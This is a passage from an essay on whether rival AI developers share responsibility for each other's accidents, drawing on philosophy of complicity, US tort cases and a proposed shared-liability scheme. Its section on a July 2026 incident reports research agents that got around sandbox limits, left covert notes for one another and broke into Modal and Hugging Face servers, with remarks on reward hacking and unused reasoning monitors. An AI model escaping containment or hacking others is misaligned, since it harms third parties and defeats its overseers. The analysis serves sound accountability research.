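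A developer has no authority over a rival's staff, so its share of responsibility would normally be smaller than the manager's. That share grows when the developer can foresee how its rivals will respond. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned about the pressure to keep up, so they can easily foresee the effect of their own haste. Their choices also look voluntary, since they have shown that they can slow down briefly.

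This combination of causation, foresight and choice seems a better basis for complicity than Lawson's, because it can separate developers whose haste influences their rivals from the many people who merely know about the race. Under it, a small laboratory that nobody is trying to beat would not be complicit, while a leading developer would be complicit only in accidents that its pace or published methods helped cause.

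### Complicity through a professional role

Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, objects to Kutz's reliance on intentions for a different reason, which is that people who face blame tend to describe their intentions flatteringly. Kutz discusses Miriam, a pacifist who works in a university laboratory on technology that the US Defense Department pays for and will probably use in weapons. She insists that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that this makes no psychological sense, given what she does all day. Pauer-Studer answers that some people are so good at deceiving themselves that they feel no tension.

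Pauer-Studer would instead ask whether a person's account of their job is consistent with the rules and aims of the institution they work for. Her example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who prosecuted concentration-camp officers for corruption and unauthorised killings, and obtained an arrest warrant for Adolf Eichmann. Morgen had no intention of taking part in the extermination of the Jews and was shocked to discover it. But he saw himself as an ordinary judge upholding justice, in a system that made justice impossible. Pauer-Studer argues that this contradiction makes him complicit, whatever he intended.

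Pauer-Studer's test does not show that one developer is complicit in what another does, because it requires an institution with rules and aims, and the race has neither. It applies more naturally to people inside a company. A researcher who says that her job is to protect the public would fail the test if her employer worked in a way that made protection impossible, but not if it only sometimes overruled its safety staff. Pauer-Studer also rejects the simpler view that everyone with a professional role in an organisation is complicit in its acts, since some stay to resist from within.

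The test could apply between companies if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set up the standards body they have discussed. The body would have rules and a purpose, and a company could not consistently call itself a responsible member while working to make the rules useless. Kutz's original principle would also apply, because the members would intend to write and enforce the standards together. If they knowingly agreed on weak standards and one member's model then caused a disaster, the others would be inclusive authors of the standards that permitted that model, even if their own models were safe.

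## When does the law hold rivals jointly liable?

Philosophers disagree about whether a company can be responsible for an accident at a rival, but judges have had to decide much the same question about drivers, hunters and manufacturers. The American cases below fall under tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Normally she must prove that the defendant's own act or product hurt her. Judges have made several exceptions, and whether an exception could apply to AI developers depends on the reason for it.

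### The driver who hit nobody

The Supreme Court of Delaware's *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968) concerned two teenage coworkers, Ronald Bierczynski and Robert Race, who were driving to work in separate cars. Cecil Rogers, driving the other way with his daughter, saw them come down a hill almost side by side at 55 or 60 miles an hour, more than twice the speed limit, with Race on the wrong side of the road. Race swerved back behind Bierczynski, lost control, and slid about 300 feet into Rogers's car. Bierczynski stayed in his own lane and stopped about 35 feet from the crash without hitting anyone.

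A jury found both drivers liable, and the court agreed. Everyone who takes part in a road race is liable if the race injures an outsider, whichever car does the damage, because each racer "has induced and encouraged the tort".

Both drivers denied that they had been racing, but the court thought the word unimportant. It was enough if they were deliberately competing for speed, or if Bierczynski kept up his speed to stop the other driver, Race, from passing him. The second possibility requires no agreement between the drivers. It resembles Pachocki's description of OpenAI's research on self-improving AI as the only way to remain at the frontier. A driver who won't let another car pass need not want a contest, so the two drivers might well fail Bratman's test for a shared intention, but the court held that such a driver could still be liable.

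However, Bierczynski admitted driving at 45 mph in a 25 mph zone, so he was careless regardless of his effect on Race. Competing to build a better product is normally lawful and often useful, so the racing rule fits AI developers only if their own pace is careless.

When the rule does apply, it can make up for weak evidence about what caused an accident. In *Wyatt v. Clendaniel*, a later case, the Supreme Court of Delaware saw little independent evidence that a driver's negligence had caused a death, but still thought there was enough evidence of racing to put that question to a jury.

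The court in Rogers's case relied on the doctrine of concert of action. Section 876 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, gives the usual statement of it. As the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) quotes the section, a person is liable for harm that somebody else wrongfully causes if he does any one of these things:

- He acts wrongfully in concert with the other person, or under a common plan.
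- He knows that the other person is breaching a duty, and gives him substantial help or encouragement.
- He gives the other person substantial help in bringing about a wrongful result, and his own conduct also breaches a duty to the victim.

The first ground for joint liability is a common plan, which can be a tacit understanding. This is close to Kutz's idea of complicity, because it depends on people doing something together. The second ground needs no shared goal, but it requires knowledge and real influence. It resembles the combination of causation, foresight and choice that seemed the best basis for complicity among developers.

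In the earlier example of Google's shortened safety tests, OpenAI's product announcement alone would probably not make it liable, because OpenAI might not have known how Google would respond. The case against OpenAI would be much stronger if it had rushed its own tests, seen Google do the same, and then rushed even more to stay ahead.

### Two hunters and one pellet

Judges sometimes hold several people liable even though none of them encouraged the others. In *Summers v. Tice*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1948, three men were hunting quail. Charles Summers had walked uphill, in plain view of the other two, when a bird flew up between them and him. Both fired towards him from about 75 yards away. One pellet hit Summers in the eye and another in the lip.

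Most of the damages were for the eye injury, and the pellet that caused it could have come from only one gun. Under the normal rule, Summers would have recovered nothing for his eye because he could not prove which hunter had shot him. The court thought this unfair to an innocent man when both defendants had been careless towards him. It told each hunter "to absolve himself if he can", and since neither could, each was liable for all the damage.

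Earlier courts had reached similar results by treating careless hunters as if they were acting in concert. The California judges thought this was "straining that concept", and that the better reason for holding both men liable was that both would otherwise escape liability. We can therefore learn little about shared agency from their ruling. Each hunter had to answer for his own carelessness, and the court only changed who had to prove whose pellet did the harm.

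The ruling also doesn't apply to Feinberg's drunk drivers, because everyone knows which of them hit somebody. It would apply to AI developers only if several of them had been careless towards the same victim and nobody could tell whose model had hurt him.

### The blasting caps

*Hall v. EI Du Pont De Nemours & Co., Inc* (1972), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, is closer to the AI industry's situation. Between 1955 and 1959, thirteen children in ten states were hurt in twelve accidents with blasting caps, the small charges that set off dynamite. The caps carried no warning. An explosion often destroyed the markings that would have identified the maker, so the children sued the six manufacturers that made up virtually the whole American blasting cap industry, along with their trade association.

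The children alleged that the companies had known of the danger and dealt with it together. Through the association they collected figures on accidents, which showed between 86 and 137 a year. They jointly considered putting a warning on each cap, decided against it, and lobbied against laws that would have required one.

The manufacturers replied that rivals could be jointly responsible only if they had conspired to do harm or had formed a business together and shared its profits. Judge Weinstein disagreed, holding that liability depended on whether they had joint control of the risk. He cited an old New York case in which two men raced horses down a crowded street and only one hit somebody. The court held both liable because "it was the race that created the condition that resulted in the accident".

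Weinstein described three ways to show joint control:

- The companies explicitly agreed on what safety features to include.
- They behaved so similarly that one could infer a tacit agreement.
- Each independently followed the same industry-wide practice. This could be enough when the victim had no way of identifying the maker.

Weinstein also considered a broader theory, called enterprise liability or industry-wide liability, under which an industry bears the foreseeable costs of its activity. The children would have to show that the manufacturers were jointly aware of the risk and had a joint capacity to reduce it. He stressed that the theory suits small industries, because a rule that is fair for five or ten producers might be clearly unreasonable for thousands.

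Weinstein's opinion is weaker authority than it may seem, because he was deciding only whether the case could go ahead. He did not find that the manufacturers had been careless, and they said that labelling each cap might not have been technically feasible in the 1950s. In a companion case, three families knew who had made the caps that hurt their children. Weinstein dismissed each family's claim against the company that had not made the cap that hurt their child, because the family could sue the maker and did not need joint liability.

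The allegations would satisfy Petersson's test for blaming a group. The manufacturers had no common board, but they had considered what they could do together and decided not to do it. Their position was like that of the two people at the girder, except that the manufacturers had allegedly agreed not to act.

The opinion may also worry developers considering sharing safety knowledge. The accident figures that the manufacturers collected together became evidence against them, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to stay out of bodies like the Frontier Model Forum. Weinstein anticipated this worry, writing that joint liability would not be a "punishment" for setting up industry-wide institutions. Staying out would not necessarily protect a company either, because following a common practice could count against it. The children's complaint was about what the companies did with the figures,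 so developers who learn of a danger together and fix it would be in a much better position than those who leave it alone.

### A drug with two hundred makers

Judith Sindell's mother took DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Sindell later had a cancerous tumour removed and blamed the drug. She sued eleven of the some 200 companies that had made DES, though after so many years she could not find out whose pills her mother had taken.

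The Supreme Court of California rejected every existing theory of joint liability in her case. The hunters' rule did not fit because both possible culprits in *Summers* were defendants, whereas the company that made these pills might not be among the few she had sued. The court also held that the companies had not acted in concert merely by relying on one another's tests and copying one another's marketing. It called this "a common practice in industry" and feared that treating it as concert would make almost any manufacturer liable for every defective product in its field.

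The judges refused to impose industry-wide liability for three reasons. There were far more companies than in the blasting-cap case, and they had not handed any safety work to a trade association. The Food and Drug Administration also closely controlled how they tested and labelled drugs, so the judges thought it would be unfair to make a company pay for harm caused by another's pills just because it had followed the industry's standards.

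The court then invented a new rule, market-share liability. If the companies in court had together sold a substantial share of the DES that Sindell's mother might have taken, each would pay in proportion to its own share. A company with 30% of the market would pay $300,000 of a $1 million award. A company could avoid liability only by proving that it had not made the pills, as one did by showing that it began making DES after Sindell was born.

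This rule is closer to the separate-responsibility view than to the collective one it resembles. A company might pay for a tumour its pills did not cause, or pay nothing for one they did, but over many lawsuits these errors should roughly cancel out, so that each company pays for about as much harm as its own pills caused. The majority defended the rule on this ground.

Three of the seven judges dissented. Justice Richardson objected that a company could have to pay even when, much more likely than not, it had played no part in the injury. He also attacked the majority's argument that drug companies could better afford the cost, calling a defendant's wealth "an unreliable indicator of fault".

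The decision counts against Lawson's version of complicity, under which anyone who knowingly contributes to a harmful outcome is accountable for all of it. The court would not hold the companies liable for all of the harm, even though, according to Sindell, they knew or should have known that their drug could cause cancer.

### How the AI developers compare

The table lists the features that mattered in these cases.

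| Feature | Where it mattered | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Each rival was careless towards the victim | All four cases | Disputed |
| Each rival spurred the other on | Street race | Probably, according to insiders |
| There were few rivals | Blasting caps | Yes, about half a dozen |
| They all knew of the danger | Blasting caps | Yes, and several have warned of it |
| They dealt with safety through a common body | Blasting caps | Partly, through the Frontier Model Forum |
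| No regulator dictated their safety standards | DES, where one did | Largely true in the United States |
| Nobody could tell whose act or product did the harm | Hunters, blasting caps, DES | Rarely so far |
| Their products were interchangeable | DES | No |

The developers look more like the makers of blasting caps than the makers of DES. They are few, they know the danger, and they have a common body that passes on some safety information. Unlike the drug companies, they cannot say that a regulator dictated their standards. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that President Trump has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves and that Congress has stopped short of regulating them.

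But a court would first have to find that each developer was careless. As Weinstein explained, carelessness depends on how likely a harm is, how serious it would be, and what it would cost to prevent. Suppose a hole in a filter creates a one in 10,000 chance of an attack that would do $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, so a company that refused to spend $1 million on closing the hole would look careless. This test is hard to apply to AI because nobody knows how likely the harm is. A developer couldn't defend itself merely by showing that its rivals took no more care than it did, because courts have sometimes found the safety practices of a whole industry inadequate.

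Identifying the culprit has been easy so far. After the break-ins of 2026, companies could tell from their own test records which model was responsible. In such cases, Weinstein's companion ruling points to suing the company whose model did it. Rivals might still be liable, but only under the racing rule, which applies even when it's clear who caused the crash.

Liability would be harder to settle if an attacker could have used any of several companies' models. Suppose a terrorist gets help with a weapon from one of three chatbots, each with the same badly designed filter, and then destroys his computer. If all three companies had been careless and investigators could not find out which chatbot he used, the hunters' rule could make each company liable for all of the harm.

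Market-share liability would work badly for AI developers. It made sense for DES because every company used the same formula, so a company that sold twice as many pills probably did about twice as much harm. AI models differ in what they can do and in how well their makers protect them, so a developer with few customers could be responsible for most of the danger.

### A proposal to make rivals pay

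Even a developer that lost in court might be unable to pay the damages, a defendant lawyers call judgment-proof. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, notes that estimates put the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion, far more than any AI company could cover. Once a possible disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, making it larger gives the company no further financial reason to take care.

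Friedman proposes that the other developers pay any damages that the responsible developer cannot. He takes the idea from the state associations that step in when an insurance company fails. His default trigger is that the damages exceed the responsible developer's ability to pay, though he also considers other thresholds. The remaining developers would divide the excess according to how risky each is, using a formula that might include each one's computing power, model size, and AI revenue.

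Suppose one of five developers causes $900 billion of damage and can pay only $300 billion. If the other four have risk scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, they divide the remaining $600 billion in those proportions:

| Risk score | Payment |
|---|---|
| 4 | $240 billion |
| 3 | $180 billion |
| 2 | $120 billion |
| 1 | $60 billion |

Friedman expects this to change how companies treat safety tools. Today a company has little to gain from developing a tool that rivals can easily copy, and even less from giving it away. If the company had to help pay for its rivals' disasters, it would benefit whenever they became safer.

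Suppose the company with the leaky filter has a risk score of 2, and that warning its rivals would lower the chance of such a disaster by one in 2,000. The warning would save it $60 million on average ($120 billion divided by 2,000), so self-interest should lead it to warn them if doing so costs less than that. Friedman also thinks developers would press one another to accept safety agreements and outside audits, and he would add an exemption from competition law to remove any doubt that this is legal.

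One objection is moral hazard, which means that companies may take more risks when others will bear part of the cost. Friedman replies that the other companies would pay nothing until the responsible company had paid all it could, so its own money would work like an insurance deductible. He admits that this might destroy a company whose expertise people need after a disaster. If the others began paying earlier, he would limit the damage to incentives in other ways, such as treating their payments as loans that the responsible company must repay.

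He adds that the moral hazard already exists. A company that cannot pay for a disaster leaves the cost to the victims, who have little influence over the company. Under his scheme, the cost would fall on rivals, who know the technology and would have a strong reason to complain.

This is a good answer to the claim that the scheme would make companies more reckless, but a less convincing reason to expect much more care. A company that would go bankrupt anyway has no new reason to be careful, so the improvement has to come from its rivals, who may not be able to see what it is doing. Anthropic would not let METR publish much of its evidence about how AI was speeding up research, and a competitor would presumably learn even less. The formula could also make a large, careful developer owe more than a small, reckless one, because computing power and revenue measure a company's size better than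 its carefulness.

The scheme is also limited, as Friedman acknowledges, because it only determines who pays once a court has found somebody liable. If courts rarely find anyone liable, developers will have little reason to fear one another's disasters.

### The suit against five developers

A new lawsuit may soon show more about how judges see the developers. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The groups want a judge to bar the companies from further developing ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and similar products, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They quote the companies' leaders on the danger and object that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

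The groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog report based on the complaint, lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- using or releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
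- using or releasing models that break into other people's computers
- using or releasing models that can slip out of their developers' control

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a wrong that harms the public at large, and cite past incidents and possible future harm. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response, and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling.

The suit tries to prevent a catastrophe, whereas the four older cases were brought after somebody had been hurt. It names five rivals but does not depend on joint liability. A judge could find each company's own practices unlawful without holding any of them responsible for the others.

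Suing all five developers together still has a practical advantage, because an order against all of them would relieve much of the pressure they put on each other. If the order bound only one, the others would be free to overtake it. Other plaintiffs have sued only one company. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs, for example, blames a series of harms to ChatGPT's users on OpenAI's "quest to win the AI arms race". It treats the race as OpenAI's motive and does not seek to hold the rivals liable for it. When Florida requested outside oversight of OpenAI's new models, the company responded that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company", Claims Journal reports.

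Some of the same developers face the opposite accusation. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate suit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI down.

### From liability to blame

None of these rulings proves moral responsibility, because judges also want to compensate victims, give companies a reason to take care, and have rules that work when evidence is missing. The majority in Sindell openly relied on the companies' ability to bear the cost, which may be a good reason to make a company pay but isn't a reason to blame it.

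Market-share liability relies heavily on such aims, so it is poor evidence about blame. The hunters' rule is better evidence, since it applies only to people who were careless, but it cannot show that either man was to blame for the other's shot. The racing rule is the most useful because the court based it on what Bierczynski himself had done to encourage Race. His encouragement is also a moral reason to hold him responsible, and would be even if no court had adopted it.

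The cases give less support to Held's argument, which would blame developers for failing to organise. The judges in Sindell's case doubted that people could be liable for encouraging one another to do nothing. American law also does not generally require strangers to rescue anyone, so the passengers in Held's subway car would probably owe the victim no damages, even though most people would think they had done something wrong.

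Two people who are equally liable may not be equally to blame. After the crash, Rogers had Race arrested and charged with motor vehicle violations, but not Bierczynski. The trial judge refused to let Bierczynski present this to the jury, and the Supreme Court of Delaware upheld that decision. Rogers could consistently think that both drivers should pay for the damage and that Race, who had been on the wrong side of the road, deserved more of the blame.

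The racing rule also leaves open what rivals owe each other before anyone gets hurt. Bierczynski had a duty to slow down, but the court's reasoning does not settle whether racing also gave him a special obligation to warn the other driver, Race, if he noticed that Race's brakes were failing.

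## Why might each developer answer only for its own models?

The court held Bierczynski liable for a crash in which he hit nobody because he had himself spurred another driver on. A defender of the separate-responsibility view can accept that ruling, but the view then depends heavily on what counts as a developer's own conduct. A narrow reading covers only how OpenAI trains, tests and releases its own models. A wider one also covers the effects OpenAI should expect its decisions to have on Google. The narrow reading is simpler and fits current law, but the wider one is much better suited to a race.

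### One crime or many

In the 1948 article that called collective responsibility barbarous, H. D. Lewis imagines a burglary involving five people. A habitual thief breaks in with a reluctant novice, using information from an acquaintance who has a grudge against the victim. A fourth person covers their escape, and a fifth sells the stolen goods. Lewis writes that "it is not one crime that we have but many." He thinks each person is guilty only of his own part, though it is natural to say that all five share responsibility for the burglary.

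He rejects shared guilt because it would make one person morally worse through somebody else's choice, which he finds preposterous. He allows that a prime minister may have to take the blame in public for a colleague's mistake, and he thinks better of one who does. In his view, a prime minister who encouraged the mistake is at fault, but only for encouraging it.

Another critic, R. S. Downie, argues that collectives have no moral faults because they make no moral choices, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In his 1969 reply to David Cooper, he accepts that a collective can have a responsibility that does not reduce to its members' responsibility, but denies that it is a moral one. Jan Narveson thinks only individuals can literally be responsible, and would hold each to account in proportion to their contribution.

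Steven Sverdlik's *Collective Responsibility* (1987) explains how several people can be responsible for one outcome even if nobody answers for anyone else's acts. Suppose four people push an enemy's car off a ledge, which none of them could do alone. Each is responsible only for his own pushing. But each pushed in order to destroy the car, so each is responsible for destroying it.

Sverdlik then varies what people know. In one case, terrorists blow up a railway bridge as a train crosses it. The driver helped to cause the deaths, since the train would not have been wrecked if he had not driven onto the bridge, but he is innocent because he had no reason to suspect anything. In another case, three passers-by could together save an unconscious man trapped under a beam. Two notice him and walk on, while the third is reading a book and doesn't see him. Only the first two are responsible for his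 death, although it took all three to let him die.

The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Sverdlik as saying that it is unfair to blame a person for a result he "did not intend to produce", but Sverdlik also accepts that people can be responsible for harm they cause recklessly or negligently. If a roof tile falls on a pedestrian, the manager who could have foreseen it is responsible, but his ten-year-old son, who handed the tile to a worker, is not. By this standard, AI developers who don't intend a catastrophe can still be responsible for one, depending on what each company foresaw or could have foreseen.

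Cooper defends collective blame by pointing out that people regularly blame clubs and nations, and that such groups can outlast any particular set of members. The AI race might also outlast its present members, but that isn't enough to make it blameworthy, since a traffic jam can persist through a complete change of cars and nobody blames the jam. Smiley argues that only one notion of moral responsibility, a "distinctly Kantian" one, requires a group to have intentions. She offers an alternative for corporations, clubs and nation states, which are all far better organised than a set of rivals.

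### When the members are companies

These critics were mainly concerned with individual people, and on a strict reading Lewis and Narveson would rule out blaming OpenAI too. Lewis calls a social structure an abstraction that cannot bear guilt, so anyone who fully accepts his view has to look for guilty engineers and executives.

The separate-responsibility view must therefore treat a company as a single agent, which Lewis would have refused to do. French, List and Pettit have given reasons for treating it as one. If they are right, Downie's argument supports the view, because a company with a board and decision rules makes choices and a set of racing companies does not. Sverdlik's account is the easiest to adapt, because he discusses only the responsibility of individuals for what they do together and leaves open whether a corporation can be responsible in its own right.

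Companies also have fewer excuses than people. Lewis was thinking of the war guilt of ordinary Germans, and he urged readers to remember how little one citizen could do about a ruthless government and how hard it was to foresee events. Google, by contrast, is one of about half a dozen developers and employs people to study the risks.

Blaming a company unfairly can distress its employees and lose its shareholders money, and many of them will have had no say in what the company did. This may seem less serious than blaming a person unfairly, because the company itself cannot feel guilt or lose friends as a person might.

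### Careful companies and careless ones

*With group power comes great (individual) responsibility* (Miller, 2021) illustrates this unfairness with a carmaker that asks three engineers whether a cheaper ignition switch is safe. One says it isn't, one has doubts, and the senior engineer says it is. Company policy calls for a single report, so the senior engineer writes it and the board relies on it. Six drivers die. In a second version, the engineer who thought the switch unsafe also pleads with her superiors, writes to the board and publishes a warning, and the company demotes her. A theory that spreads the company's guilt over all its members will give her a share, which Miller thinks is unjust.

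A careful developer could be in a position similar to the engineer's. Suppose one company tests every model for six months, shares its findings with rivals and keeps asking for a common limit, while another releases its models after a week. If the second company's model causes a disaster, it would be odd to hold the first equally guilty. The comparison isn't perfect, though, because a careful developer that stays in the race still puts some pressure on the others.

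One reply is that innocent members bear only a lesser kind of blame. Miller answers that if this blame were light enough to be fair to them, it would be too light to make anyone put things right.

Another worry is that if a whole group is responsible for dealing with a problem, each member may leave it to the others. Michael Zimmerman denies that sharing responsibility makes anyone's portion smaller. In his example, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several people push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle. If they were dividing a fixed amount of responsibility, they could reduce their guilt by recruiting more helpers. Zimmerman concludes that each is fully responsible, barring excuses such as coercion.

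Zimmerman is probably right about guilt, but companies also respond to costs, which can be divided. Suppose a developer could spend $30 million on monitoring that would prevent, on average, $100 million of damage by its own models. If it had to pay for all of that damage, the monitoring would be worth buying. If five developers split all damages equally, the monitoring would save it only $20 million, so it would have a financial reason not to buy it.

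The same split would give the company more reason to help its rivals. Suppose it could spend $5 million on a warning that would prevent $100 million of damage by a competitor's model. The warning would save it nothing if each developer paid only for damage by its own models, but $20 million if all five shared the bill. Separate liability therefore rewards a company for making its own models safer but gives it no reason to help with anyone else's. Friedman's scheme is meant to avoid this trade-off by making rivals pay only after the responsible company has paid all it can.

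Lewis objected to shared guilt, but he could have accepted a shared compensation fund as a practical device. He noted that a teacher who cannot find the culprits may punish a whole class, partly so that the pupils will deal with the offenders themselves. This does not make the innocent pupils guilty, and Lewis thought teachers should do it as little as possible because it leaves a lingering sense of injustice.

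### Rules for each provider

Current rules mostly make each developer answer only for its own models. The European Union's AI Act places duties on each provider of a general-purpose AI model. If the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk, its provider must test it, assess and reduce the risks, keep it secure, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety protocols and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

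None of these laws makes one developer answer for another's model. A company could obey all three and still push its rivals to hurry. Lawmakers have a practical reason to limit responsibility this way, since it is much easier for an inspector to find out whether OpenAI tested a model than why Google shortened a test.

Separate duties can still slow a race. If every developer has to test for the same eight weeks, none can get ahead by testing for three, and none has to worry that a rival will. This works only where the rules set a common standard and somebody enforces it. California leaves each company to write much of its own safety framework, so a hasty company can promise less than a careful one.

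### The break-in at Hugging Face

The separate-responsibility view is strongest when one company's models do the damage and everyone can tell which company that was. The clearest example so far is OpenAI's July 2026 accident.

That spring OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It ran their work in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many of the models' agents (copies working on tasks by themselves) were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. As OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, they got around both restrictions by using a service that supplied them with software. They left notes for each other in it and reached the internet through it.

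OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this. One team noticed an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity disabled the software service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had made a new board.

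The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. Agents went looking for answers in other companies' systems. They broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and then into Hugging Face, an AI software company. At Hugging Face, they ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Some agents wrote that this was unethical and took no part.

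Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

OpenAI's own conduct explains most of what went wrong. In training, it had sometimes rewarded models for getting round obstacles in ways it did not intend. It ran the tests without many of the safeguards that protect its public products. It later found that the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Only OpenAI could have switched on its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not done so for these tests. It found that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

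Sverdlik's test for negligence gives the same answer, but applying it to a company is more complicated because knowledge is divided among employees. The team that noticed the message board in May knew something that the leaders of the July response did not. Perhaps no single employee knew enough to foresee the break-in. But the company had the information and failed to put it together, which is a good reason to blame OpenAI as well as particular people in it. OpenAI has since made clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a test. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

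The legal position is less clear. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company could be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law, when the hacker is an autonomous agent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, says OpenAI would have been liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent "very differently, at least for now". Hugging Face's chief executive said the company would not take legal action.

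The agent's maker is the most obvious company to sue after such an incident, but experts in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* suggest that victims might also be able to sue the company that deployed the agent or the company that suffered the breach. Those companies might then make claims against each other. Each would be in court because of its own product, decisions or security, and competing with OpenAI would not by itself be grounds for a claim.

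Competition may still have played some part if staff let the June test continue, or restarted testing in July, because they feared falling behind Anthropic. OpenAI does not list competition among the causes, but a company under investigation has little reason to volunteer that it was rushing. More evidence may come out because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI. Without evidence that competition influenced those decisions, OpenAI's own lapses seem enough to explain what happened.

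### Pushing a rival to hurry

Suppose Google cuts short its safety tests to keep up with OpenAI, as in the earlier example, and a similar break-in follows. On the narrow reading, only Google is responsible, since it could have finished the tests and accepted the delay.

Google would certainly be to blame, but that does not clear OpenAI, even on the individualist critics' view. Lewis counts encouraging a wrong as a wrong of one's own. He also discusses a poor woman stealing a loaf to feed her starving children. She alone is to blame for the theft, if anyone is, but others are to blame "for something else", namely leaving her in desperate need. Similarly, OpenAI could be to blame for hurrying in a way that pressured Google, and Google for giving in.

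According to Sverdlik, people are responsible only for their own acts, unless they bring about someone else's, as when a man pays someone to commit murder. OpenAI's influence on Google is much weaker, because OpenAI does not want Google to cut its tests and Google is free not to cut them. If OpenAI is at fault, it is for negligence or recklessness, which depends on whether OpenAI could foresee what Google would do.

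Developers' own warnings show that they can foresee such reactions in general, even if they cannot predict a particular one. According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI helped shape the wording of the employees' July statement about competitive pressure.

Narveson's rule of proportion is harder to apply here than in the Hugging Face case, because Gan's model gives no single figure for the share of the danger due to competition. We don't need to quantify the result to judge whether a company acted carelessly towards its rivals.

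### A higher standard of care among others

Miller gives the wider reading a more general basis. She considers disasters in which each person's mistake seems too small for the harm that resulted. In one example, a clerk's typing error sends out a dozen bombers with three times the bombs the planners expected. The officer who should have checked the order has fallen ill, and fog hides the damage from the pilots, who destroy a town. People feel that somebody must be more to blame than the clerk. Some philosophers conclude that the air force itself is to blame. Miller thinks we should first ask whether its members owed more care than we would expect of people acting alone.

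She argues that they often do, because acting in a group can increase both the harm a person may cause and the harm she can prevent. Someone buying one car part can ignore a one-in-a-million chance that it will fail, but a manufacturer buying a million of them should expect about one failure. Members with enough knowledge and authority also have what Miller calls caretaker responsibility, a duty to improve the group's rules. In the ignition case, this duty falls on whoever designed an approval process with three reviewers and no room in the report for dissent.

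Miller was writing about people in groups, so applying her view to companies in a race extends it. The higher standard of care applies well, because a leading developer that shortens its tests may prompt several others to do the same, so it has to consider more than the risk from its own model. Caretaker responsibility is harder to apply, because no developer has authority over the rest. But Miller also discusses sunbathers who could have saved a drowning swimmer by forming a human chain. She thinks each had an obligation to try to coordinate the others, even though they had no leader.

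She also expects the standard to rise as people learn from accidents. The first plane crash caused by an unexpected combination of failures may be nobody's fault. If another plane crashes for the same reason, even at a different airline, somebody has probably been careless. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, and Anthropic began reviewing its own test records two days later. A developer that ignored the announcement and then had the same kind of accident would have much less excuse than OpenAI had.

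These arguments lead to a middle position in which each developer answers only for what it does, but this includes the foreseeable effects of its pace and announcements on how carefully its rivals work. Before releasing a model, OpenAI would have to consider whether Google was likely to rush in response. It could reduce that risk by saying how long it had tested the model, so that rivals would not assume it had skipped the tests and feel they had to do the same.

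Ordinary competition also puts pressure on rivals, but a company has to be more careful when it expects its rivals' haste to endanger the public, just as a person with a deadly infection has to take precautions that nobody else needs. Under this position, a developer could still compete, and a rival that cut its tests would still be to blame for doing so.

Under the middle position, a developer whose own models are perfectly safe can still be responsible for some of the danger. In the five-developer example, it would answer only for the risk it adds by making its rivals hurry, whereas under Kutz's principle it would answer for the whole danger. The middle position also includes Held's view that developers should try to organise, but as a separate duty of each company.

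This view still denies that there is any guilt beyond that of the individual companies. If every developer took proper care and did all it could to organise the others, and a disaster happened anyway, nobody would be to blame. A developer would not become guilty just by being in the race, and people harmed by Google's model could demand an explanation from OpenAI only if OpenAI's conduct had contributed to the harm. OpenAI could therefore argue in its defence that Google would have cut its tests whatever OpenAI did.

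## Does "others would carry on anyway" excuse a developer?

Developers defend taking part in the race by saying that if one company stopped, its rivals would carry on. OpenAI would be using a smaller version of this defence if it argued that Google would have cut its tests anyway. The defence may excuse a developer for not stopping alone, but developers haven't yet produced enough evidence for it. It also gives any developer that relies on it a stronger reason to help its rivals be safe.

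Anthropic has set out the defence in most detail, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks.

### What Anthropic promised and what it dropped

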